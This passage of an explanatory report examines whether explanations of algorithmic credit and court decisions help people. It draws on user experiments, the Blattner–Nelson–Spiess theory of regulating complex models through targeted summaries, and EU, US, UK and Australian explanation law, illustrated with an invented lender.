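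The chess players given placebic explanations scored higher in practice than those given none, averaging 0.130 against 0.119. Their scores then fell by 21% in the test, which they took without the assistant. Shymanski and colleagues think that the empty explanations gave the players confidence in the assistant and in themselves but taught them nothing. This is plausible, though the players never reported their confidence. The researchers also discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because players gave up, took too long or made too many mistakes.

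People's opinions of the explanations did not reliably show how much they had learned. Actionable explanations did not get significantly higher ratings for how much they explained in either experiment. In the Social Security experiment, people were equally satisfied with the assistant whichever kind of explanation it gave. Their satisfaction with the practice session depended more on how well they were doing than on what they had read. A lender that surveyed applicants about its letters could therefore get the same ratings for useful letters and useless ones.

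Shymanski and colleagues predicted that placebic explanations would leave people more satisfied than no explanation, but they found no significant difference in either experiment. In the chess experiment, the explanations may have annoyed people, because most of the screen blurred whenever a new message appeared.

A refusal letter could be informative in the same way as the actionable explanations. From "An employment gap counts heavily against applicants who also have a past default," an applicant could work out that correcting either fact could reverse the decision, but they couldn't work that out from "We considered your record as a whole." However, the chess and Social Security experiments tested only whether people could learn a rule from an assistant that was always right, while an applicant contesting a refusal has to notice when the lender is wrong.

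The evidence on noticing errors is less encouraging. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations and did not improve their combined performance with the system. In another 2021 experiment, by Jesus and colleagues, people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations made less accurate decisions than people who saw only the raw data. Participants in both studies were using the system to make decisions, as a loan officer would. A refused applicant is in a different position because she knows her own history and has good reason to look for a mistake.

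### Fewer appeals, but against which decisions?

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a UCD Smurfit School press release, describes a study by researchers at the school and Trinity College Dublin. In the study, 859 British adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision that a judge or court had made with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a system-level disclosure), another read how it had reached its recommendation (a case-level explanation), and a third read no explanation. All three groups answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

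| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Both kinds of explanation raised trust. They also reduced the intention to appeal by a little under one point, though the average stayed above the middle of the scale. The press release does not include the wording of the explanations or any margins of error, so readers cannot tell how informative the explanations were or how precise the averages are.

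The researchers see this as a matter of fair treatment. In their analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Someone who loses a case may reasonably care whether the court took the trouble to tell her why. If it did, and she doesn't appeal because she accepts that the process was fair, she hasn't been cheated. People can want reasons for their own sake, and a court treats them better by giving reasons.

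The same figures support a less comfortable reading. An explanation that makes people feel respected may discourage appeals whether or not the decision was right. Suppose the invented lender refuses 100 people, and 10 of them have an error in their file that would reverse the refusal. Here are three invented outcomes:

| What the applicants receive | Appeals | Appeals by people with an error | Errors that nobody challenges |
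|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| A courteous but empty letter | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| The facts that the model used | 20 | 9 | 1 |

Without any information, applicants can only guess whether to appeal, so the 40 who do include 4 of the 10 with a good case. The empty letter deters everyone equally. The factual letter deters most of those with no case, and almost everyone whose decision contains an error finds the error. Both letters halve the number of appeals, so a survey that measured only the average intention to appeal would not distinguish them, even though the empty letter leaves more errors uncorrected than giving no explanation and the factual letter gets nearly all of them corrected.

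The court experiment reports only averages of this kind, so it cannot show which letter its explanations resembled. It also had no group that read a placebic explanation, which would have shown whether people responded to the information or to the courtesy of being given an explanation. The large role of respect suggests that courtesy mattered, but that result is based on a correlation between people's ratings of respect and trust. People who trusted the process more for some other reason might also have rated it as more respectful.

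Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, give a different account of why explanations help. In their two experiments, ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. The preference for human judges seemed to come mainly from beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case.

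If people take an explanation as a sign of accuracy, their trust is justified only when courts that explain more also make fewer mistakes. That isn't guaranteed, because a court can add an explanation to an inaccurate system as easily as to an accurate one. But a court can show respect by explaining a decision honestly, even if the decision turns out to be wrong.

Both legal experiments used imagined cases, so participants did not have to pay a fee or meet a deadline to appeal, or live with the judgement if they chose not to. People's answers may also differ from their behaviour. Lukassen and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which people's stated trust in an AI system did not match how much they relied on it.

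Imagined cases also leave out what a real litigant or applicant knows about her own life. Someone who imagines being refused a loan because of a past default has no bank records to check and no memory of having paid the debt on time. She can find the explanation reassuring but has no way to discover that it is false. An experiment that measured both reassurance and the discovery of errors would need people with real files, some of which contained mistakes.

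## Can a regulator govern a complex model through a simple summary?

A refused applicant can only react to the explanation she gets, but a regulator can set rules about what a model's explanation has to show. For example, the regulator could order the invented lender to adjust its model until applicants with an employment gap score as well, on average, as applicants without one. The regulator could then check compliance by comparing the two averages, without seeing the formula.

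In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) worked out when regulating a complex model through a simple summary is better than banning complex models, and tested their analysis on credit records. They found that the answer depends on what the regulator and the lender disagree about. A summary that covers the disagreement can be enough, even if it leaves out most of the model.

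### The order of moves

The theory describes a game between a regulator and a lender. (The same mathematics applies to an employer overseeing a hiring manager, or an insurer overseeing a hospital.) Economists call this a delegation problem, because one party lets another make a choice but limits the options. In the usual version, the first party can see what the second has chosen. Here the regulator can't, either because the lender's model has too many parameters to describe or because the lender wants to keep it secret. The game has four steps:

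1. The regulator decides whether to allow complex models and, if so, which few variables the summary must cover.
2. She sets the values that the summary must have.
3. The lender picks the model it likes best among those with the required summary.
4. The lender uses that model to score applicants.

The summary is a linear regression of the model's scores on the chosen variables, which makes it a surrogate with very few inputs. If it covers a single yes-or-no variable, it amounts to two averages:

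| Variable in the summary | Average score if no | Average score if yes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Employment gap | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Suppose the regulator can handle only one of these two summaries. She wants accurate scores, except that she wants the average effect of employment gaps removed, because gaps are more common among women. Her aim is easier to see if the lender's formula is rewritten in terms of average effects:

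score = 0.80 − 0.24 (D − 0.5) − 0.25 (G − 0.3) − 0.30 (D − 0.5)(G − 0.3)

This gives the same four scores as before. The regulator's ideal model leaves out the third term:

ideal score = 0.80 − 0.24 (D − 0.5) − 0.30 (D − 0.5)(G − 0.3)

Each party's loss is the average squared difference between the model in use and that party's preferred model. The terms of the formula are uncorrelated, so their contributions to a loss add up. The variance of D is 0.25 and the variance of G is 0.21, so the gap term's contribution is 0.25² × 0.21 = 0.0131 and the interaction's is 0.30² × 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.0047.

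### Which part each side controls

According to Proposition 1 in the paper, the regulator ends up choosing the part of the model that the summary covers, and the lender chooses the rest exactly as it would have without regulation.

The proof relies on the lender's squared prediction error splitting into two amounts, one that depends only on the summarised part of the model and one that depends only on the remainder. Once the regulator has fixed the first amount, the best choice for the remainder is the same as it was without the rule, so the lender gains nothing by distorting it to compensate.

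If the regulator gets the summary on defaults, she has no useful order to give. She and the lender agree about defaults, so she asks for the difference of 0.24 that is already there. The lender changes nothing, and her loss is 0.0131, the same as with no regulation.

If she gets the summary on gaps, she can require both averages to be 0.80. The lender's best response is to add 0.175 to the score of everyone with a gap and subtract 0.075 from everyone else's:

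| Past default | Employment gap | Lender's own score | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| no | yes | 0.85 | 1.025 |
| yes | no | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.575 |

These are the regulator's ideal scores, so her loss is 0. She has got everything she wanted from a summary that covers neither defaults nor the interaction. (One score is now above 1 and can't be a probability. The method treats scores as ordinary numbers and does nothing to keep them between 0 and 1.)

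### When is a ban better?

The regulator could instead allow only models that she can understand completely, which in this example means models with one input. She would choose defaults as the input and require a score of 0.92 without a default and 0.68 with one. This removes the average effect of gaps, but also the interaction, which she wanted to keep.

| Rule | Regulator's loss | Lender's loss |
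|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0131 | 0 |
| Complex model, constrained summary on defaults | 0.0131 | 0 |
| Simple model on defaults only | 0.0047 | 0.0179 |
| Complex model, constrained summary on gaps | 0 | 0.0131 |

Both parties prefer the summary on gaps to the simple model. But if only the summary on defaults were available, the regulator would do better to ban complex models.

Theorem 1 gives the general condition. Regulating through a summary is better for the regulator than a ban if and only if

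min average of [lender's ideal − regulator's ideal − summary]² < min average of [regulator's ideal − simple model]²

Here "summary" and "simple model" mean any linear formula in the permitted variables, and each minimum is over all such formulas. The left side is how much of the disagreement the summary cannot capture, and the right side is how much of the regulator's ideal a simple model cannot capture. In the loan example, the right side is 0.0047. The left side is 0.0131 for a summary on defaults and 0 for a summary on gaps.

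A ban makes sense only when the disagreement is fairly large. Suppose the regulator wanted only to reduce a gap's average effect from 0.25 to 0.15. Her loss would be 0.0021 if she left the lender alone and about 0.0095 with a simple model of defaults. The ban is better than doing nothing only if she wants to remove more than 0.17 of the 0.25.

A small change in what the regulator wants can also reverse the answer. Suppose she objects to any use of employment gaps, including in combination with defaults. A simple model based on defaults matches her ideal, whereas a summary based on gaps would leave the interaction in place, for a loss of 0.0047, so she should ban the complex model. Blattner and colleagues conclude that restrictions on complexity are rarely the best choice, but this depends on the regulator herself wanting a complex model. Their calculation also leaves out other advantages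 of simple models, such as letting applicants work out their own scores.

Forbidding the lender to use employment gaps would have the same effect here as the simple model, because defaults would be the only input left. With more inputs, the two rules differ, since a lender barred from using one variable can often find others correlated with it. Slides by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2023), in *Explanations with a Purpose*, describe bans on particular inputs as often inefficient and sometimes counterproductive.

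The regulator also does not need a summary when she and the lender agree on the best prediction for every kind of applicant but care about different applicants. A lender that is free to use a complex model can give each kind of applicant the right score, so there is no conflict. A simple model creates a conflict because it applies a single number to different kinds of people. In the loan example, a model based only on defaults should give a default an effect of 0.24 when 30% of applicants have a gap, and 0.33 when 60% do. If the lender fitted this model to existing customers who resemble the first population, it would be wrong about the second. A complex model avoids this problem only if the lender's data include enough cases of every kind of person the regulator cares about to predict well.

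### Choosing what to summarise

Programs that explain models are usually designed to convey as much as possible about the model's overall behaviour. For the invented lender, defaults account for 45% of the variation in scores, gaps for 41%, and their interaction for the rest. A program limited to one variable would therefore choose defaults, which is the wrong variable because the regulator has no complaint about it.

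The rule in Theorem 2 is instead to choose the variables that best explain the difference between the lender's ideal model and the regulator's. Gaps explain all of this difference and defaults explain none of it. Blattner and colleagues call a summary chosen this way "targeted" and the general-purpose kind "agnostic".

Their slides apply the rule to a regulator who worries about recessions. The lender's model uses past defaults and whether the applicant has a home-equity line of credit, a loan secured on a house that the owner can draw on when needed. Having a credit line is a good sign for repayment in normal times but a bad sign in a recession. The lender averages the two effects, while the regulator wants the model to use only the recession effect. A summary on defaults lets her correct the overall level of risk, but not the use of credit lines. A summary on credit lines lets her correct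 both, and the parties already agree about the rest of the model.

The rule has a surprising consequence when the regulator's concern is a difference between two groups. Suppose she subtracts λ times the difference between the majority's average score and the minority's from the value she places on accuracy. If m is the majority's share of all applicants, her ideal model is

ideal score = accurate score − λ / [2m(1 − m)] × [majority's share among people with this record − m]

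This raises the scores of people whose records are more typical of the minority and lowers the scores of the others. The summary should therefore cover the variables that best predict which group someone belongs to, even if they predict repayment poorly. The lender's model doesn't need group membership as an input, but somebody has to know or estimate it to choose those variables. For the invented lender, the relevant groups are men and women, and only the employment gap helps tell them apart.

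### A test on 300,000 credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested these ideas on data from about 300,000 people in the United States who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used gradient boosting and 518 variables from people's credit files to predict default within two years. The simple model was a linear formula with five variables, and each summary also covered five variables. The researchers fitted the models to 80% of the files and measured the results on the other 20%.

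The researchers computed the models that the lender and the regulator would each like best, then used Proposition 1 to work out what the lender would do under each rule. No real lender or regulator took part. In the main test, the regulator disliked differences between the average scores of majority applicants and those of ethnic and racial minorities, who made up 19.7% of the sample. The table's approval gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates if the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

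| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no rule | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex model, general-purpose summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Regulator's ideal simple model | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
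| Regulator's ideal complex model | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |

The targeted summary almost eliminated the complex model's approval gap, and that model still predicted repayment better than either simple model. The regulator's ideal simple model is the fairer comparison, because in the theory a regulator who bans complex models can dictate which simple model is used. That simple model had a slightly narrower gap in average scores than the complex model with the targeted summary, but a wider approval gap and a larger error.

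Under the targeted summary, the approval gap was zero at a threshold of 85%, but average scores still differed by 4.0 points, so there might be a gap at other thresholds. The results table also doesn't show how many people each model approved. Equal approval rates could result from more loans for minority applicants, fewer for everyone else, or some of both.

The general-purpose summary removed most of the approval gap here, although it had no effect in the loan example. It mainly covered missed payments and debts sent to collectors, which are also related to minority status. The targeted summary shared two of its five variables but added others about access to credit, such as a person's average card limit and whether she usually paid off her cards in full. A higher card limit counted in an applicant's favour in the lender's own model but slightly against her under the regulator's rule.

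The extra benefit of the targeted summary, 0.8 points, is small enough to treat with some caution. The paper gives no margins of error, but with about 60,000 people in the test sample, chance alone could easily move each approval gap by 0.4 points. (Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than this.)

The unregulated model explains 28% of the variation in repayment, the one with the targeted summary explains 21%, and the lender's simple model explains 15%. The rule therefore reduces what the lender's model could explain by about a quarter. Blattner and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of predictive power as small, and the errors do look similar.

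That simple model is also a weak benchmark. A linear formula with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, nearly as low as gradient boosting. One commercially available credit score alone had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model with the targeted summary. Neither is a good example of an interpretable model, because few people could follow a formula with 518 terms and the commercial score may itself be a black box. But these results suggest that the five-variable formula lost a lot of accuracy by using so few variables, not just by being linear. Blattner and colleagues report the same pattern with ten or twenty variables in both the simple model and the summaries.

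In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model would predict in a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whose card applications had recently been refused, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. The targeted summary reduced the error in bad times from 0.178 to 0.156. The general-purpose summary did almost as well, because similar variables predict default in general and default in a recession.

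The paper claims that both sides gain from allowing complex models with a summary. The first test supports this claim whether the regulator or the lender chooses the simple model used for comparison, but the second supports it only in part. In the second test, the lender puts 80% of the weight on good times and 20% on bad times. Its error with the targeted summary is 0.131, which is lower than the 0.142 it would get with the regulator's simple model but higher than the 0.123 it would get with its own. A lender in that position might prefer a rule that only required the model to be simple.

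Blattner and colleagues published a single page of this work in the proceedings of a 2022 conference on economics and computation. They last revised the full paper in May 2024, when they rewrote its summary around the question of what regulators of complex algorithms should regulate. Jann Spiess's faculty page at Stanford GSB does not list the paper among his journal articles.

### Would the summary work outside the model?

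The proofs use squared error, but applicants care more about whether they get the loan. Under the rule on gaps, the invented lender's scores for the four groups are 0.875, 1.025, 0.725 and 0.575. The regulator gets the summary she asked for whether the lender keeps its threshold at 0.75 or lowers it to 0.70. At 0.75, the lender refuses everyone with a past default, which is 50% of applicants instead of 15%. Women are no longer over-represented among those refused, but only because the lender also refuses people with a default and no gap, 80% of whom would have repaid. At 0.70, it refuses exactly the same people as it did before the rule.

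The regulator could apply the rule to approvals instead of scores, requiring the same approval rate for people with and without gaps. This would stop the lender from escaping the rule by moving its threshold, but it would not protect people with past defaults. If the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 75%, its most profitable way to comply is still to refuse everyone with a default. Blattner and colleagues expect their results to be similar for yes-or-no decisions. They may be right when there are hundreds of variables and many borderline cases, but with four groups, the difference between regulating scores and regulating approvals matters a great deal.

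The paper's solution also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does. If she does, she can easily set the right values for the summary. If her concern is group differences, she needs only two ordinary regressions on the chosen variables, one predicting repayment and the other predicting group membership. In practice, the lender usually holds the repayment records, and a regulator who had to rely on the lender's account of them might demand the wrong values. The paper's more general version of the game allows for this problem but does not solve it.

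The lender must also compute the summary honestly. A dishonest lender could choose whom to include in the averages and so pass the test on gaps without changing its model. For applicants with a gap, it could average the scores of only those without a past default, which would give 0.85. For applicants without a gap, it could use a sample in which two-thirds had a past default, which would also give 0.85. Every score would be real, as with other kinds of selective disclosure. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the sample herself and running the model on it. She also needs to know that the lender will use the same model afterwards, and for that she could use the kind of cryptographic commitment that Kroll and colleagues proposed.

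The theory also assumes that the lender wants only accurate predictions, which is why the regulator can safely let it choose the rest of the model. A lender that wanted to avoid minority customers could comply with a rule on five variables and look for substitutes among the other 513. The test did not cover this, because the simulated lender never tried to evade the rule.

The credit files did not record race or ethnicity, so the researchers estimated it from people's names and addresses and assigned each person to the most likely category. An auditor would realistically have to do something like this, and the American consumer finance regulator uses a similar method. Random mistakes would make a real gap look smaller. For example, if 10% of the people in each category belonged in the other one, the measured gap would be 80% of the true gap, so a true gap of 5.7 points would appear as about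 4.5. A measured gap of zero would still mean a true gap of zero. Mistakes related to people's credit records are more serious. Minority applicants who live in mostly white areas may be more likely to be misclassified, and their credit records may also differ from those of other minority applicants. The estimates could then show no approval gap when there is one.

Finally, everyone in the main sample already had a card, so the approval gaps were calculated for people whom some lender had accepted. They provide little evidence about applicants whom lenders normally turn away.

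### Inspecting a model before or after its use

A regulator who can't see a lender's model could wait for its results and punish the lender if they are bad. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, compare this with inspecting the model after the lender has trained it but before anyone uses it. They argue that only algorithms can be inspected this way, since a human loan officer has no complete set of rules to inspect in advance.

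In their example, a lender chooses between a risky rule that gives credit to many people and a conservative rule that gives it only to safe borrowers. One time in four, the lender's data show that a downturn is certain. Otherwise, there is a two-thirds chance of good times. The lender always prefers the risky rule, but the regulator wants the conservative one when a downturn is certain. Inspecting the lender's choice costs the regulator c.

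| What the regulator does | What the lender does | Regulator's average payoff | Lender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always uses the risky rule | 2 | 4 |
| Severely punishes every bad outcome | Always uses the conservative rule | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspects every rule before use | Uses the risky rule unless a downturn is certain | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspects only if the risky rule meets a downturn | The same | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

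Punishing bad outcomes makes the lender too cautious, because it can lose money through bad luck as well as bad decisions. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a milder punishment would work with these numbers, though not in general. The last option is cheapest because the regulator has to inspect only a quarter of the time. But she must be able to find out afterwards what the lender knew when it chose its rule, and the harm has already happened by the time she looks. Wrongful refusals are also harder to catch this way, because a refusal produces no repayment record that could trigger an inspection.

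Gillis and colleagues show how a coarse description can fail by adding a third rule to the same example, an imprecise one that nobody wants. If the regulator's summary only separates the imprecise rule from the other two, she can't stop the lender from taking too much risk. If it separates the risky rule from the other two, she can, because a lender barred from using the risky rule will choose the conservative one in its own interest. Both summaries sort three rules into two categories, but only the second separates the two rules that the regulator and the lender disagree about.

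Gillis and colleagues also discuss running the model on a set of test cases instead of summarizing it. Gillis and Spiess developed this idea in 2019 and compared it to the stress tests that regulators use on banks. A summary shows how a model treats a few variables across many people, while a test shows how it treats particular people with all their variables. Tests may be easier to carry out, and they suit a regulator who is concerned about a few kinds of applicant.

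A regulator worried about people with both a default and a gap could submit one such case to the invented lender and get the score of 0.40. The summary on defaults would show her an average of 0.68 for people with a default, and the summary on gaps would show 0.625 for people with a gap. For a model with 518 variables, she would first have to know which combinations to try.

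## How much explanation does the law require?

In Blattner and colleagues' theory, a regulator orders a summary of the lender's model and checks it herself. Most existing laws instead require the operator to tell people something about the decisions it makes about them, and leave it to those people to complain. The required explanation is nearly always partial. The European Union's highest court has even ruled that sending someone only a complex formula does not satisfy the law.

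### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The company refused because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

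CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it owed her nothing more than she already had: a score and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court found that this information did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score.

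A statement about weights can tell a person very little about her own case. The surrogate fitted to the invented lender's model subtracts 0.24 for a past default and 0.25 for an employment gap, so the lender could say, almost accurately, that the two count equally on average. But that statement would be the same for every applicant, including the 85% who got their loans.

The federal court's decision was final, but the firm gave CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the firm had already complied. CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the firm should hand over. The court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least four things:

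- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the firm had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everybody in their thirties gets the same number of points

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the firm's answer against a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion advising the judges, Richard de la Tour (2024) adds that the expert asked for the details of at least 25 comparable people, without hiding their identities. Someone could put each person's data into the formula and see whether it produced the recorded score. If the invented lender passed off its surrogate as its real model, a single applicant with a gap and no default would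 reveal the substitution, because her recorded score would be 0.85 but the formula would give 0.745.

The Vienna court had good reason to want the firm's information checked. The firm had told CK that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. She could see this contradiction without a formula or an expert. The firm's account had too little detail to explain the decision, but it gave her something to compare with the result. Without it, she would have known only that the phone company had refused her.

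The contradiction might have arisen because the firm used one calculation for the phone company and a different one for its reply to CK, or because it described a single calculation badly. Nobody could tell which without making the firm explain more, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much more EU law required.

### What the Court decided

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

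The GDPR separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. It mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding by itself, so it was unclear whether people had such a right. The Court held that they do, and that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce her credit profile. That explanation covers both how the system works and how it reached her result.

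The judges relied partly on the law's wording in different languages. "Meaningful" in the English version corresponds to "useful" in the Dutch and "relevant" in the Romanian, and they decided that the information must be all three, as well as easy to understand. But they argued mainly from the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest decisions. A person can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for a decision, so the explanation has to be good enough to use in a challenge.

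The firm fails this test if it simply sends CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation, because the Court considered neither of them concise or intelligible enough. Even if its model is complicated, the firm must explain in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.

The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the Vienna judges to decide whether one would be enough in this case.

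The word "actually" also matters, because it means the explanation must be faithful to the procedure the lender used. Suppose the invented lender explained a refusal with its surrogate and told the applicant that her employment gap lowered her score by 0.25. In the real model, removing the gap would have raised her score by 0.40. The lender would have described a procedure it never applied, so such a surrogate probably falls short. A counterfactual is safer because it describes how the real model behaves.

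But one counterfactual may still not be enough. If the lender says only "Without the gap, you would have got the loan", the applicant does not learn that it also used her past default, and the Court wants people to know which of their data went into the decision. The lender would do better to give her both counterfactuals. This is easy with two inputs, but a complex model can have too many counterfactuals to list, and the judgment does not set out how to choose among them.

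The Court also dealt with the contradiction between the result the firm had told CK about and the profile it made for the phone company. If the firm had never given her that profile, she could demand it as part of her personal data, and the firm would have to explain why the two differed. The partial explanation therefore led, in principle, to a right to a fuller one.

An earlier ruling prevented the credit-rating firm from arguing that the phone company had made the decision. As Richard de la Tour explains, in a December 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, the credit-rating firm could have said that it only supplied a number, and the phone company could have said that it didn't know how the firm had calculated it.

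### Who may see the secrets?

Austrian law generally denied people access to data about themselves if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country cannot apply such a blanket exclusion. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

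This takes the decision away from the party with the strongest interest in secrecy, and a judge could see the formula even if CK never does. Cofone and Strandburg recommend a similar approach for sensitive material.

When the Vienna court referred the case, it pointed out that a person who does not receive the details may be unable to tell whether the explanation she gets is true. It asked whether a judge or an authority could check the firm's account on her behalf. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the judge or authority must see the protected material to balance the parties' rights, but it did not describe any procedure for testing the explanation against the model.

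The expert had asked for both a short account, which CK needed to understand the decision, and the formula and other people's scores, which somebody needed to verify that account. The Court was right that a formula is a poor explanation for most people. But its ruling is much clearer about her right to understand the decision than about anyone's duty to verify the account. An authority that has the material could do both, if it has the staff.

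The GDPR gives a loan applicant a direct way to check the facts a lender holds about her. She can demand a copy of her personal data, and this right doesn't depend on how well the lender explains its logic. If the lender has wrongly recorded that she defaulted, she could find the mistake this way without learning anything about the model.

### Reasons on an American refusal letter

American law requires less explanation of the model but is more specific about the letter sent to a refused applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her. The duty applies whether a model or a loan officer made the decision.

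Under Regulation B, a lender may not simply tell a rejected applicant that they did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The placebic letter "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" would therefore be unlawful in the United States. The official commentary also requires the reasons to match the factors the lender considered or scored, and advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

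But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The invented lender could probably comply by listing "past default" and "length of employment", although she could not learn from these about the interaction, the threshold or which change would have got her the loan. The lender can still influence the list by choosing which applicant to compare her with.

An explanation can meet the American minimum without meeting the European one, and vice versa. A European court might find a list of reasons too thin because it doesn't show what would have changed the result. A single counterfactual about the employment gap leaves out the default, and an American lender may not omit a principal reason. One sentence would do much to satisfy both requirements: "You have a past default and an employment gap, and with only one of them you would have got the loan."

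The American duty rests on a statute, so an agency cannot abolish it by withdrawing guidance about algorithms. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) still design their method around it. Its main limitation is that it covers only credit, so it doesn't require employers to give reasons when a model rejects a job application.

### Has the EU's newer right begun?

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Article 86, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the system is one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

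Unlike the GDPR's right, this one also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It would apply when a loan officer looks at the score and then makes up her own mind. It also puts the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. In a case like CK's, that could be the phone company, which may know little about how the credit-rating firm calculated the score.

The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave it as 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, then postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. These include systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness, according to the law firm COBALT.

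Formally, the start date of Article 86 has not changed. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out duties for the organisations that make and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable does not mention it. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy-law think tank FPF, notes that the general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to provisions without their own dates.

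An applicant may have to wait for an explanation. The rule that makes a system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

The lender would have a stronger argument from the rules about older systems. As amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were already in service before the postponed duties start only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Every credit model in use today is older than December 2027. Read literally, this provision puts all of them beyond Article 86 for now, and leaves them there until somebody redesigns them. The Omnibus's preamble adds that new copies of an old system share its exemption. (Systems intended for public authorities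 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

This reading would give lenders a reason to put a model into service shortly before the deadline and then leave its design unchanged. A court might not accept this reading, since the preamble mainly concerns technical requirements and certification, not people's right to ask questions. But a refused applicant who relies on Article 86 today can expect the lender to dispute the claim.

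She may not need Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the same right, because the GDPR already covers fully automated refusals. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the new right may therefore have little practical effect. It adds most for people when a human makes the decision about them and uses a score without simply following it.

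The Act also does not define a meaningful explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's definition should apply. That seems sensible, since an applicant might otherwise get a worse explanation just because a loan officer had glanced at her score.

### Britain and Australia

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most kinds of significant decision without meaningful human involvement, as long as they provide safeguards. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it, and have a human intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health.

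"Information about the decision" could mean very little. The British version of the GDPR still contains the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when interpreting that right, but they need not follow it, because the EU's court decided it after the UK had left. The British safeguards give people more help with contesting a decision than with understanding it, and an applicant who can get a person to look at her file again may care less about the quality of the first letter.

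Australia has chosen system-level disclosure, which does not give people the reasons for decisions about them. From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to its Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision, so an organisation cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result.

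The table below applies the five laws to the invented lender. The wording in the last column is also invented, and a court might ask for more.

| Law | When the duty applies | A short version that might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
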